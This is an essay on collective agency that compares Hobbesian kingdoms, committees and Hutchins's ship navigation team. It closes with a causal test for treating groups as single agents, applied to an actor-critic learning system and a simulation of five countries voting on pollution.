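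One could object that a commonwealth gets a will when it gets a sovereign, who is part of it. Martell replies that, by the same reasoning, a bridge would get a will when it got an overseer and would speak whenever he spoke for it. A note in Hobbes's earlier *De Cive* is harder for Martell to explain. It says that a multitude that accepts one man's will as the will of all is "endued with a will" and able to act voluntarily. Martell takes this to mean that someone wills on the city's behalf, which Hobbes could explain only after he had worked out his theory of representation. That reading is possible but not the most natural one.

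A group can simulate an agent very well without being one. Suppose the head of a merchant company signs a contract to deliver wool. If the company were an agent, it would now have an obligation and would try to meet it. Since the members have declared themselves the authors of the signature, the obligation falls on them. Hobbes thinks that citizens typically have sufficient reason to do what they are obliged to do, so the members deliver the wool. "The company agreed to deliver the wool" is false on this view, but the buyer can still use it to predict what will happen.

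On a functional account of agency, it isn't clear what the company lacks. Pettit's bottle-lifting robot counts as an agent, and it has no heart either. If the members also find another road when the usual one floods, and do so reliably in the company's name, the company behaves much as an agent would. In Pettit's model of a group with one spokesperson, which he takes from the same chapter of *Leviathan*, the spokesperson's words give the group its attitudes rather than describe ones it already had, because the members have accepted that they will act on those words. A functionalist who denies that a king's country is an agent therefore needs a reason other than its lack of a brain. The usual reason is that the country's mind, if it has one, adds nothing to the king's.

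### Redundant realism

*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend, 2013) describes two older traditions that List and Pettit contrast with their own view. Authorization theory, which comes from Hobbes, holds that a group agent forms when people authorize some part of the group to speak and act for the whole. Animation theory, which Pettit traces to the influence of Hegel, holds that a force beyond the members animates them and creates a single centre of agency. One example is the belief that the spirit of a nation moves its citizens. Pettit rejects animation theory as mysterious because he thinks explanations of social life should need nothing beyond individuals and their relations.

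The complaint about authorization theory is nearly the opposite. List and Pettit call it a "redundant realism". It is realist because it accepts that group agents exist, and redundant because everything this commits one to is, in the words Townsend quotes, "already expressible in individual-level language". For example, "The kingdom intends to invade in spring" means that the king has ordered a spring invasion and his subjects have undertaken to obey him. The sentence is true, but it is only a shorter way of talking about people.

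This translation mentions the subjects as well as the king. If nobody obeyed him, he could want an invasion without the kingdom intending one. The claim that one can redescribe a group in terms of individuals is therefore weaker than the claim that its attitudes are those of one individual, even though both seem true of a kingdom like this.

Hobbes also allowed an assembly to be sovereign by majority vote, but Pettit thinks this doesn't avoid redundancy either. In both cases the group takes over a voice that is available "off the rack", from one person's will or from a count of votes. To construct a voice of its own, a group has to be able to revise what its members' votes would produce. It might take a straw vote on each issue, compare the result with its earlier decisions and, if they conflict, discuss which to give up. Since there are usually several ways to restore consistency, the members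 have to make a choice that their votes on the separate issues don't settle.

Townsend finds this puzzling because people must seemingly already be able to act as a group to form a group that can act. Hobbes's account avoids this puzzle because each subject can submit to the king separately, so the feature that makes a monarchy redundant also makes it easy to see how one could begin.

### Whose goals and whose intelligence

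Bryce Huebner argues in *Macrocognition* (2013) that some groups literally have minds, but he too excludes groups like the kingdom. His first principle, quoted in Blomberg's review of the book (2014), is not to posit collective mentality where the group's behaviour results from an organizational structure set up to achieve the goals of "a few powerful and/or intelligent people". Blomberg takes this principle to cover cases in which a few people use an organization as a tool, so that all its intelligence derives from their deliberation and treating it as an agent would explain nothing more.

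An example from Townsend helps to show why it matters whose goals a decision serves. A television station asks three viewers whether it should drop one of two programmes to show Olympic diving. A majority wants it to drop one of them, but one majority opposes dropping the first and another opposes dropping the second. This is a problem for the station, which has to fill the evening, but not for the viewers, who have nothing to decide together. If they pooled their money and bought the station, the same answers would become their problem. A ruler's advisers are like the viewers before the purchase, as long as their advice serves only the ruler's purpose.

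Huebner's wording and Blomberg's gloss can give different results. Suppose the sole owner of a shipping company wants to make money and leaves everything else to her staff. Brokers choose the cargoes, captains choose the routes, and managers decide when to buy another ship. The company is structured to achieve one person's goal, so Huebner's wording counts against a collective mind. But hardly any of the company's intelligence comes from her deliberation, so on Blomberg's gloss it could still have one. Huebner's wording would also exclude many ordinary companies, which founders often set up to enrich a few investors. The gloss is the better test because it depends on how an organization works now, and the founders' intentions may explain little about a company fifty years later.

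The other argument for reduction concerns changes in membership. Pettit's requirement that a group agent keep updating its attitudes as people come and go amounts to variable realization, which means that different things can play the same role. *Distributing cognition* (Huebner, 2008) illustrates the idea with an engine. A camshaft has to be a cylinder with lobes, whereas a valve lifter can be anything that lifts valves. Huebner thinks mental states resemble valve lifters, and he requires that a collective's mental states be understandable independently of those of its members.

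A founder who decides everything in her firm and wants it to grow can replace the accountant, the drivers and the sales staff one after another without changing the firm's goal. This looks like variable realization, but we would also expect it if the goal were simply hers, just as a householder's plans stay the same when the plumber is replaced. If someone who wants to sell the business takes the founder's place, the firm's goal changes immediately from growth to sale, and nothing in the firm's organization determined what the new goal would be. Before the change, one could only have guessed what the firm would do without its founder by guessing who would succeed her and what that person would want, just as one would have to guess what the rescuers on the beach would have done with a life raft.

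This dependence does not by itself show that there is no agent, because an agent can depend on a part that nothing else could replace. The robot would also lose its goal if an engineer gave it a processor programmed to knock bottles over, and few committees would keep their views if opponents took every seat overnight. The founder is a special case because she is herself an agent with exactly the attitudes in question. Once we have counted those attitudes as hers, the firm's dependence on her gives no reason to count them again as the firm's.

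### When an office outlives its holder

A monarchy usually continues after the king dies, and a company fills its chief executive's post when she resigns. Let $h(t)$ be the person who holds the office at time $t$, and $x_{h(t)}$ that person's attitudes at the time. If the holder decides everything, the group's attitudes are

$$G_t = x_{h(t)}.$$

At any one time this is a dictatorship, but over a century no single person's attitudes are the group's throughout.

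That isn't enough to give the office a mind. If a village's oldest resident favours a new road and then dies, the next oldest resident may oppose it, but nobody has changed their mind. Likewise, if every monarch starts afresh, "the crown's policy" is only one person's policy followed by another's, and the redundancy charge applies to each reign.

It is different when earlier decisions limit what the present holder can do. The group's attitudes then depend partly on what they were before:

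$$G_t = u(x_{h(t)}, G_{t-1}),$$

where $u$ stands for the rules by which the group updates its attitudes. A new chief executive may inherit a ten-year lease, an approved budget and an agreement with a union, none of which she would have chosen. She can try to renegotiate them, but in the meantime the company acts on them. Its plans have survived a change in the person who realizes them, as variable realization requires.

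A defender of Huebner's first principle could answer that the inherited plans still came from a powerful person, the previous chief executive. This is a fair reply if she alone wrote them and nobody has had to interpret them since. But the company would then reduce to two people and a rule for combining their decisions, much as the court with two specialists does, and no longer to the person in charge.

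### Officials who choose the means

No ruler can attend to everything. Pettit distinguishes hands-on control from control at arm's length, in which the spokesperson lets standard routines run and steps in only if something goes wrong.

Suppose a queen orders her ports to turn away ships from a city with plague. A harbour master learns that the *Marigold* has come from there and sends it back to sea. The queen has never heard of the *Marigold*. Pettit points out that a group acts on more attitudes than its spokesperson states, because members draw conclusions from what the spokesperson says, and he thinks this is true even when one individual speaks for the group. It is natural to say that the state intended to keep the *Marigold* out, although the queen had no intention about that ship.

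She would usually have agreed if anyone had asked her, and then the harbour master is only applying her goal to facts she doesn't know. But suppose her brother is on board and she would have made an exception for him. The state now turns away a ship that its ruler would have let in. She can reverse the decision when she finds out, so she still has final authority, but until then the state is acting on an intention she would reject.

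How far this goes depends on how much the queen's instructions leave open. An official who applies a single rule adds little. Ministers told to "protect the kingdom's trade" must decide whether that means lower tariffs or a larger navy, and by choosing they partly set the goal. Much of the intelligence is then theirs, so on Blomberg's reading the case falls outside Huebner's first principle. If the ministry keeps its interpretation under the next queen, the case also begins to pass the test of variable realization. Officials with discretion over means therefore remain instruments only as long as the ruler's goals are definite enough to determine which means would serve them.

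### Promises, debts and laws

Pettit distinguishes three ways of telling others what one intends. Someone who merely reports an intention can later say that she misjudged her own mind or that she has since changed it. If she avows the intention, she gives up the first excuse, and if she pledges it, she gives up both. A group's spokesperson can't claim that she misread the group's mind, because her words gave the group the attitude. A group can also pledge its intentions when others' trust is worth enough to it.

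Suppose a king borrows money in his kingdom's name and promises to repay it, but privately plans not to. His treasury doesn't know this and starts setting money aside. On Pettit's account, the kingdom's intention comes from what the king says, so the kingdom intends to repay although the king doesn't. A dictator can misrepresent his opinions just as a strategic voter can. The kingdom's attitudes can still be reduced to those the ruler declares, but this is a weaker claim than saying the kingdom's goals are his own.

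A debt that outlives the king need not belong to some further agent, since even the goddess Athena could owe money for a ship. The same is true of a firm with one member. A baker may be the sole owner, director and employee of a company that owns the oven and owes the miller for flour. The law separates the company's debts from hers, but she does all the thinking, and the company's plan to open a second shop is her plan. The company also has no other members with whom she could form a group.

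Townsend suggests that a group's standing as a person may depend partly on how other persons recognize it. This view suits debts and treaties well, and it explains how the baker's company can be a party to a contract without having a mind separate from the baker's. Blomberg similarly doubts that a corporation must be a genuine cognitive system to take moral responsibility.

Whether law and earlier commitments limit a ruler's control depends on what happens if she ignores them. A queen who keeps a treaty because breaking it would ruin her credit is still making the decision herself. If a court can annul her orders and the army obeys the court, she is not a dictator on the questions the court controls.

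Autocratic states differ widely in this respect. On Pettit's account, coercion alone would not stop such a state from being a group agent, since a conscript who fights to avoid prison can still foresee that he is contributing to the state's war. The harder question is where the state's attitudes come from. An autocrat who inherits ministries, debts and treaties that he can't simply discard heads something with a fair claim to be a group agent, unlike a warlord whose followers disperse when he dies. A state can also move from one condition towards the other, for example when its ruler dismisses every judge and official who might resist him.

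### If committees are redundant too

List and Pettit believe that a group which reasons from premises, like the court that deduces liability from its findings, escapes the charge they bring against Hobbes. Sylvan (2012), in *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, denies that they have shown this. As he states it, their position combines two claims: that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals, and that groups depend on their members so holistically that one can't predict facts about the group from facts about its members. They infer both claims from the observations that a group must often believe things few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often depend on members' attitudes to other propositions.

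Sylvan objects that a group's belief may depend quite neatly on members' attitudes to the same proposition, provided that those attitudes can be weaker than belief. In the court that votes on the premises, two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. But all three may be willing to let "liable" stand as the court's view, and the court's belief could consist in that willingness. One could then infer the court's belief from its members' attitudes to liability, even though most of them disagree with it. Sylvan notes that theories of this kind are popular among philosophers who write about joint belief, and that List and Pettit never discuss them. He considers their second observation ambiguous, and irrelevant to reducibility on the only reading that makes it true. He regards the claim about prediction as either false or uncontroversial.

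List and Pettit (2012) replied to Sylvan and three other critics in *Episteme Symposium on Group Agency*. A defender of their view could respond that the judges let "liable" stand only because the procedure has already derived it from their votes on contract and breach. That seems right about how the belief came about, but Sylvan's claim is about what the belief consists in. A belief can consist in the judges' willingness to let "liable" stand even if the procedure caused that willingness.

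If Sylvan is right, talk of group agency is as redundant for a well-run committee as it is for a kingdom. Anyone who denies on that ground that the kingdom is an agent must say the same of the committee. Alternatively, one can accept both as real group agents that are nothing beyond individuals and their attitudes, as Sylvan recommends in the title of his paper. The two would still differ, because the committee's attitudes depend on several people's judgments and the kingdom's are those of one person. A theory like Sylvan's even slightly reduces the king's control over what the kingdom believes. If a kingdom's belief consists in its members' willingness to let it stand, the kingdom doesn't believe that the war is going well just because the king does, since his generals have to go along with it too.

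According to Blomberg, Huebner answers the objection that collective minds are superfluous by saying that individual minds would be superfluous for the same reason, since the interaction of computational subsystems in the brain can also explain a person's conduct. This reply may support the case that the committee has a mind, but it does little to support the same claim about the kingdom. Explaining a person's conduct by subsystems replaces the person's beliefs with something of a different kind, while explaining the kingdom's conduct by the king's beliefs and goals replaces one set with an identical set.

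### A ruler for life and an office with successors

Suppose one ruler decides everything in her country for life, and her arrangements end when she dies. In another country, each person who takes office inherits laws and commitments that she can't cancel alone.

The first country's attitudes reduce to the ruler's on every question that reaches her, if we count what she declares and not what she privately thinks. The second country's attitudes may reduce to those of several holders, living and dead, together with the rules that connect their decisions, but they don't reduce to the present holder's.

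Officials can have great influence in either country. If the harbour master's report alone determines whether the plague rule applies, changing his report always changes whether the ship may dock, so his influence on that question is 1. His influence on whether there should be such a rule is 0. In the second country, earlier rulers also have influence. If the last king had not signed for the loan, the treasury would not be repaying it now. The living queen's opinion of the loan may make no difference.

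When the ruler for life dies, her country is like a committee that changes its dictator. In the second country, a treaty can remain in force under a queen who would never have signed it, so there is some reason to consider the commitment the country's own.

Treating the first country as an agent adds very little for someone who already understands the ruler, except in cases like that of the *Marigold*, where officials act before she hears about it. Treating the second country as an agent helps most just after a succession, when someone who knew only the new queen's opinions would wrongly expect the repayments to stop. It helps less as she replaces inherited policies with her own, and it would not help at all if she could cancel all of them on her first day.

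## A ship's navigation team with one plotter and a shared chart

A new ruler learns what the state has promised partly from written treaties and accounts, and records can also connect people who work side by side. When a large ship is near land, several of its crew take measurements, a plotter combines them on a chart, and others steer by the result. The plotter resembles a planner whose subagents send in reports, except that everyone nearby can see what he is writing.

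Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) studies such teams aboard US Navy ships. Hutchins, a civilian scientist at a Navy research centre, set out to study how individuals think at work. After his first period at sea, he decided that the thinking was spread across the team, and came to treat the whole team as "a cognitive and computational system". Philosophers have since disagreed about whether such a team has beliefs of its own, for example about where the ship is.

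### The fix cycle

In open water, one person usually does all the navigation. When a ship enters or leaves port, the work can be too much for anyone to do alone, and a team takes over, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. Its main job is to produce fixes, which are positions marked on the chart. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a team of up to ten people on a helicopter transport ship did this about every three minutes:

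1. At a signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks through telescopic devices called alidades. They read off each landmark's bearing, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north.
2. They report the numbers over the intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. The plotter draws a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported angle. The ship must be somewhere on every line, so it is where the lines cross.
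4. The navigator and an assistant, who supervise the work, interpret the chart and the log and give orders to the helmsman.

Suppose a lighthouse is two miles due north of the ship and a tower is three miles due east. The correct bearings are 000 and 090. If a bearing taker reports 080 for the tower, the two lines cross about half a mile south of the ship's true position, and the plotter cannot see the mistake on the chart. The team therefore uses a third landmark. A chimney to the north-east, at 045, gives a line that misses the false position by more than a third of a mile. The three lines then form a large triangle instead of a tiny one, so the plotter knows that something is wrong.

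A bearing taker can do his job while thinking of the bearing as three digits on a scale, but the plotter has to think of it as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins found that bearing takers often miss implausible readings for this reason, although they know what the numbers are for. Because of that knowledge, bearing takers meet Pettit's condition that members foresee what they are contributing to, but a subagent with a narrow instruction may not. The senior members may understand the whole procedure, but Keller and Bazerman note that nobody is aware of everything happening in it at any one moment.

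### Who represents the ship's position

Huebner uses this team as an example of a collective mind. He writes, in a passage that Blomberg quotes, that "no individual crew member represents the ship's location". In his view, the chart represents it, as a result of coordinated work that no member could have done alone.

Blomberg raises the objection that the plotter represents the ship's position. The plotter can't reliably find the position without the others, but once he has drawn the lines, he takes the ship to be where they cross. His dependence on the others doesn't seem to matter, since someone who reads in a newspaper who won an election knows the result, even though she could never have counted the votes herself.

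A lone navigator in open water takes the bearings, draws the lines and surely knows where the ship is. It would be odd if he lost this knowledge as soon as someone else took the bearings for him, which makes Huebner's claim that no individual represents the ship's position even harder to accept. But Huebner doesn't need that claim, because the plotter and the team might both represent the position. The dispute would then be about whether the lines on the chart mean anything to the team as well as to the people who read them.

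### A record for members or a representation for the system

The Navy's paper chart guides the ship, but only through people who interpret it. This puts it between a record for its readers and a representation for the system. The departure board in a railway station is a record for its readers, because it has no effect on where anyone goes unless someone looks at it. If a ship's computer calculates the position and moves the rudder whenever the ship drifts out of the channel, the calculated position is a representation for the system, because it guides the ship without anyone reading it.

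Huebner thinks the need for interpreters matters less than it seems to. A sceptic assumes that marks on paper get their meaning from people's thoughts, while the thoughts have a meaning of their own. Huebner answers that a person's interpretation of a chart also depends on other things, partly on representations in the brain that the person is unaware of and partly on shared standards for drawing and reading charts.

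He then compares the team to a single brain. Activity in the visual cortex may represent a vertical line because of how later stages of visual processing use it, even though no neuron knows what a vertical line is. Philosophers call such states subpersonal because they belong to parts of a person rather than to the whole person. By analogy, the lines on the chart could represent the ship's position because of how the rest of the team uses them. Bearings fit this comparison well, since a number that is only a string of digits to the bearing taker becomes a direction at the next stage. The finished chart fits less well, because the people who use it know what it represents.

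Robert Rupert, a philosopher who is sceptical of group minds, doubts that the standard theories of mental representation apply to groups. On one such theory, which Huebner discusses in his dissertation, a state represents something if it has acquired the function of indicating it. Rupert objects that a document such as a court's opinion gets its meaning entirely from the people who produce it. The chart is a better candidate for a group's representation than a court's opinion. The plotter learns the ship's position by drawing lines on the chart, so the point where they cross indicates where the ship is before anyone has a belief about it. Rupert could still reply that the crossing point has this function only because people designed charts to be used this way.

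Blomberg accepts that the lines have two roles, one for the plotter and one within the team, but considers this a modest conclusion. It means the chart represents the position for the team the way a forager's waggle dance represents the distance and direction of food for a colony of honeybees. For the chart to mean to the team what it means to the plotter, the team itself would have to be sensitive to the standards for getting a position right. Blomberg suggests looking for this sensitivity in how the team deals with others. For instance, if another ship radios that the reported position must be wrong, the team might check its bearings and withdraw the report, whoever is on duty.

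### Whether the team's beliefs explain anything

Rupert argues in *Against Group Cognitive States* that we should not attribute a cognitive state to a group unless it explains something. In his example, Microsoft sends Sally a job offer, gives her an office key and starts paying her. The decisions and messages of the people who hired her, along with the physical things they used, already explain all of this, so there is no need to add that Microsoft itself intends to develop a new operating system.

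Rupert's argument applies easily to the navigation team, though he does not discuss it. The bearing takers saw the landmarks, the recorder passed on the numbers, the plotter drew the lines, and the navigator ordered a turn because he saw on the chart that the ship was near a shoal. Saying that the team believed the ship was near a shoal adds no further cause of the turn.

Huebner again replies that individual beliefs, such as the plotter's, would then be superfluous too. Rupert gives two answers. The first is that we have independent evidence of individual minds, including each person's awareness of having thoughts. He puts little weight on this, because people are often wrong about what goes on in their own minds.

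He puts more weight on the difference between eliminating a whole kind of thing and eliminating unnecessary examples of it. Psychology identifies patterns in behaviour that neuroscience can't express naturally, partly because very different physical states can realize the same belief. That is a reason to accept that beliefs exist. But we should posit no more beliefs than we need, and the individual crew members' beliefs explain the ship's turn in the same psychological terms as a team belief would.

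Rupert illustrates this with great tits looking for food. Each bird visits a site in proportion to how much food it has found there, so if one site has 80% of the food and another has 20%, the population will split between them in roughly those proportions. The split is the sum of the individual birds' visits, even though it looks as if the population had worked out how to use the food efficiently.

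Describing each member separately doesn't explain how the navigation team works. If the intercom between the bearing takers and the recorder fails, the same people with the same skills can no longer produce a fix in the same way. Any explanation has to include how the members are connected, but this doesn't require giving the team a belief of its own. Rupert's argument is therefore convincing against adding a team belief once we know what each member believed. It is less convincing against calling the team a cognitive system. Rupert leaves open whether some groups have a cognitive architecture, meaning a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms that produces intelligent behaviour. A team with fixed roles and standard procedures is one of the better candidates for having one.

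### Why committees fail Huebner's third principle

Huebner himself rejects many supposed group minds. His first principle excludes organizations that serve as tools for a few powerful people. His third principle excludes a group whose computations are no more sophisticated than its members' if those members have the same kind of capacity we want to attribute to the group.

Blomberg points out that this excludes List and Pettit's committees. Even when the premise-based procedure leads the court to a conclusion that most judges reject, it uses a kind of reasoning that each judge can do alone.

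Blomberg thinks this principle comes more from a view about how minds are built than from a concern about superfluous explanations. Huebner agrees with List and Pettit that a group has a mind only if one can make sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He also requires that a network of specialized computational systems produce that behaviour. He thinks this is the most plausible account of how individual minds work, and he holds groups to the same standard.

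It is unclear whether the navigation team passes. Reading a number off a scale is very different from locating a ship, so the bearing takers fit Huebner's description of specialists. But working out the position from bearings is the plotter's own job, and in open water one person does the whole computation. The team works faster, but that doesn't make the computation more sophisticated. Seifert and Hutchins also report that sailors start with the simplest jobs and move up through the team, so a plotter has usually done the earlier steps himself. The members' current jobs make the team look like a network of specialists, but their full range of abilities makes it look more like the court.

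A group can fail the third principle and still be a group agent in the functional sense, which depends on what the group's states do, not on how complicated its parts are. So Blomberg thinks Huebner's project is partly independent of List and Pettit's. Conversely, the navigation team could be a cognitive system without having goals of its own if its only job were to tell the ship's officers where they are.

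### The chart as the plotter's notebook

Instead of a plotter who uses a chart or a team that has a mind, there might be a plotter whose mind includes the chart. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a view that allows for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their best-known example, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind, and he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. It matters that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it.

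The chart could be part of the plotter's mind in the same way. He has it in front of him throughout his watch and relies on it for where the ship was twenty minutes ago instead of memorizing it. Clark and Chalmers also allow that another person could serve the same role as the notebook, for instance in an unusually close couple. If so, the crew might be part of the plotter's mind as well, and the system would be one large agent with the plotter at its centre.

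This is less plausible for the crew than for the chart. Otto accepts what is in his notebook without checking it. The plotter draws a third line in case one of the bearings is wrong, so he treats the bearing takers more like witnesses than like his own memory.

Davis (2020), in *Extended Minds, Collective Minds, and Group Agents*, argues that minds can extend into other people and that this provides a basis for the mental states of groups. But if the chart is part of a mind because of what it does, we still have to find out whose mind it is. A lone navigator could use the same chart in the same way. A shared record is therefore compatible with a single extended agent, a group agent, or several people who use the same record without forming a group agent.

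### Using and correcting the chart without the plotter

Suppose the plotter faints just after drawing his lines. If nobody else can read them, the chart was much like a private notebook. If the navigator reads the chart and orders a turn, the ship has acted on a position without any further thinking by the plotter. Keller and Bazerman's account supports the second case, since the navigator and the assistant interpret the chart themselves.

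It also matters whether others can correct what is on the chart. Seifert and Hutchins were surprised by how many errors the teams made, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them before they affected the final result. Members check one another's work as well as doing their own, and some ships have an evaluator who monitors the process without doing any of the computation.

In one case, someone asked a novice navigator how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbour at 1600. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the harbour entrance. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked that distance from the entrance, without allowing time for the return. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching saw at once that the point was too far out. If the ship was an hour from harbour, for example, it could go west for only another hour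 and a half, because the return would then take two and a half hours. He could catch the error easily because the novice had made it on a chart they could both see.

Such corrections can work in two ways. If a colleague has to persuade the plotter to redraw the line, the plotter is like the presiding judge who consults others before she rules. If a supervisor can order the line redrawn, and the ship follows it while the plotter still disagrees, the position on the chart is no longer simply the plotter's opinion. The navigator and the assistant can presumably do this, since they supervise the plotter.

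Even that would not prove that the team is a group agent. Station staff correct the departure board and hundreds of passengers act on it, but that doesn't make the passengers a group agent. To be a group agent, the people using the record would also need a common way of deciding what to do when circumstances change.

### What depends on the plotter

The plotter is not a dictator in this team. The team usually adopts his answer about where the ship is, but others can correct it. The officers decide where the ship should go, and his opinion on that may not count at all. The team's attitudes may still reduce to those of several members together with the rules that connect them.

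With only two lines, any change in one bearing taker's reading moves the point where they cross, so each reading has an influence of 1 on the plotted position. A third line reduces the influence of a careless reading, because the plotter can notice that the lines form a large triangle and ask for another sighting. If the new reading is correct, the final position is the same as it would have been without the mistake.

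Seifert and Hutchins write that navigation teams developed in conditions where members are often replaced. A new plotter can continue from the positions already on the chart, but like the consulting judge's successor, he would mostly reach the same result from the same evidence. He also has to keep to a planned course that he might not have chosen. This shows that the plan isn't his own, but it probably came from the ship's officers, so it may not be the team's either.

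The best evidence that the team has to be understood as a whole comes from an emergency described in Hutchins (1991), *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, in which a ship lost its gyrocompass while entering a harbour. The gyrocompass had given the bearing takers directions relative to true north. Without it, a team has to add each landmark's angle from the ship's bow to the heading on the magnetic compass and then correct for the compass's errors. According to UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to Hutchins's book, the team tried 13 orders for adding these terms.

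After a chaotic period, the team settled into a stable new division of labour that looked designed. Some of the changes were deliberate, but Hutchins found that the division of labour itself arose as each person adjusted to what his own task seemed to require. He concludes that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it.

The team need not have believed anything about how to divide its work, even though knowing everything the plotter believed would not have been enough to predict this arrangement. People crossing a lawn can wear a convenient path into it without anyone planning the route, and we don't credit them with a collective belief about where it should go. Huebner's second principle rules out collective mental states in such cases, where a group's behaviour arises from simple rules that its members follow. The sailors'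 task was harder, and they could recognize and keep a good arrangement once they had it. But if Hutchins is right that nobody in the team had the new division of labour in mind until it existed, the way they arrived at it is better explained by several people adapting to one another than by a plan the team had.

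## Voting countries and a two-part learning system: a causal test for collective agency

People have so far relied on judgment to decide whether it helps to treat a navigation team or a kingdom as an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. The test compares a detailed model of a group's members with a simpler model in which the whole group is one rational decision-maker. If the simpler model correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the members, the group counts as a collective agent. The standard is purely behavioural, so a group can meet it without its members understanding what they contribute to.

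Evaluators of AI systems could use such a test. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, finds little guidance on when to assess them as individuals and when as collectives. Testing single drones may miss what a swarm can do, but treating every collection of AI components as one agent may hide important differences.

### Finding out what someone acts for

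MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn. To find out whether he does it to keep the grass green, one could replace the lawn with grass that needs less water and see whether he waters less. If he does, the consequences of watering were driving his behaviour.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on the idea that something is an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

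The lawn experiment changes a mechanism, meaning a rule that determines how something happens, such as how grass responds to water. Mr Jones's watering policy is also a mechanism. Ordinary causal models assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) points out that this assumption fails when decision-makers are present, because Mr Jones can change his policy in response to new grass. That paper's causal games allow for such effects, and Jørgensen and colleagues use them to describe groups.

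### The consistency condition

The test relies on three ideas. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that better serve a goal. A best response is a choice with the highest expected utility, given how everyone and everything else behaves. An abstraction is a simpler model of a system, together with a translation from the detailed model to the simpler one.

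Suppose the price of electricity doubles for a family of four. In the detailed model, each person decides how much less to use, and the total is the sum of their reductions. In the simpler model, a single imaginary customer decides the total. If both models give the same total after this change and every other change under consideration, the simpler model is a valid abstraction.

In general, let $y$ be an intervention in the detailed model and $V$ what then happens there. The function $\tau$ translates outcomes into the terms of the simpler model, and $\omega$ translates interventions. Leaving out some notation, the condition is

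$$P_{\text{detailed}}(\tau(V);\, y) = P_{\text{simple}}(V^*;\, \omega(y)),$$

where $V^*$ is what happens in the simpler model. One can intervene on the members, let them respond and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and let the single agent respond. Both routes must give the same probabilities for every intervention that $\omega$ translates, and also when nobody intervenes.

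Anything maximizes a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a non-trivial agent. Such an agent's decision rule must differ for at least two ways the rest of the system could work.

Sharing a goal is not enough to pass the test. Suppose two colleagues each choose between an old and a new filing system. Both get a utility of 2 if they both use the new one, 1 if they both use the old one and 0 if they choose differently. If both use the old system, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new system, so the simpler model, which treats the pair as one agent, makes a false prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a pair with these payoffs passes if each member instead chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues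 acknowledge that their procedure for discovering agents mistakenly classifies a human and a robot with a shared goal as one agent. Giving several copies of a language model the same goal therefore doesn't by itself make them one agent.

### An actor and a critic

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Actor-critic systems divide this work between two parts, an actor and a critic. Suppose such a system sends parcels by a north road or a south road and receives a reward of 1 for each parcel that arrives on time. The critic forecasts the reward for each road, and the actor chooses which one to use.

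The two parts have different utilities. The actor's utility is the critic's forecast for the road the actor chooses, whatever happens to the parcel. The critic's utility is highest when the squared difference between its forecast and the actual reward is smallest, so on-time delivery does not in itself increase it.

Suppose the north road is clear 70% of the time and the south road 20% of the time. A parcel arrives on time with probability 0.9 on a clear road and 0.1 on a jammed one. The critic's best forecasts are

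$$\text{north: } 0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

$$\text{south: } 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

The actor chooses north. If roadworks make the south road clearer than the north by the same margin, the forecasts swap and the actor switches to south. If the roads stay the same but the company starts rewarding late parcels instead, the forecasts become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor again chooses south. A single agent maximizing the actual reward would make the same three choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for all such probabilities in a one-step model with two actions and two states. The pair therefore behaves as an agent whose goal is actual reward, although neither part has that goal.

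This solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues discuss. If we treat the critic as the only agent, a standard analysis implies that the system has no incentive to influence the roads or the reward, because the critic aims only to forecast accurately. Yet the system clearly does try to influence them. Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could also model the pair as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues explain why that is legitimate.

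The one-agent model has no variable for the critic. If someone tampers with the critic so that it always rates the south road higher, the actor chooses south even when north would bring more reward, and the model can't represent why. The pair is a collective agent only with respect to changes in the actions, the roads and the rewards. This limit need not count against calling the pair an agent, since a person with a brain injury may also stop pursuing her goals effectively. But it means that whether the pair counts as a collective agent depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method.

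### Five countries voting on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country using a vote to decide how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2,$$

where $q$ is the pollution of the citizen's own country and $Q$ is the world total. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ differ between citizens. The first two terms make pollution at home worthwhile up to a point, and the third makes a citizen worse off as the world total grows. Interventions such as taxes or advocacy lower $a$ by up to 0.1 from a starting value between 0.35 and 0.65.

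In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens are players, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the simpler model, the players are the five countries. Each has a utility of the same form, with its own values $A$, $B$ and $D$. The experiment measures how well this simpler model predicts each country's pollution after interventions on citizens.

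To fit the model, Jørgensen and colleagues first observed how a country's pollution changed with the world total when they intervened only in other countries. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' goals, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that result without intervention.

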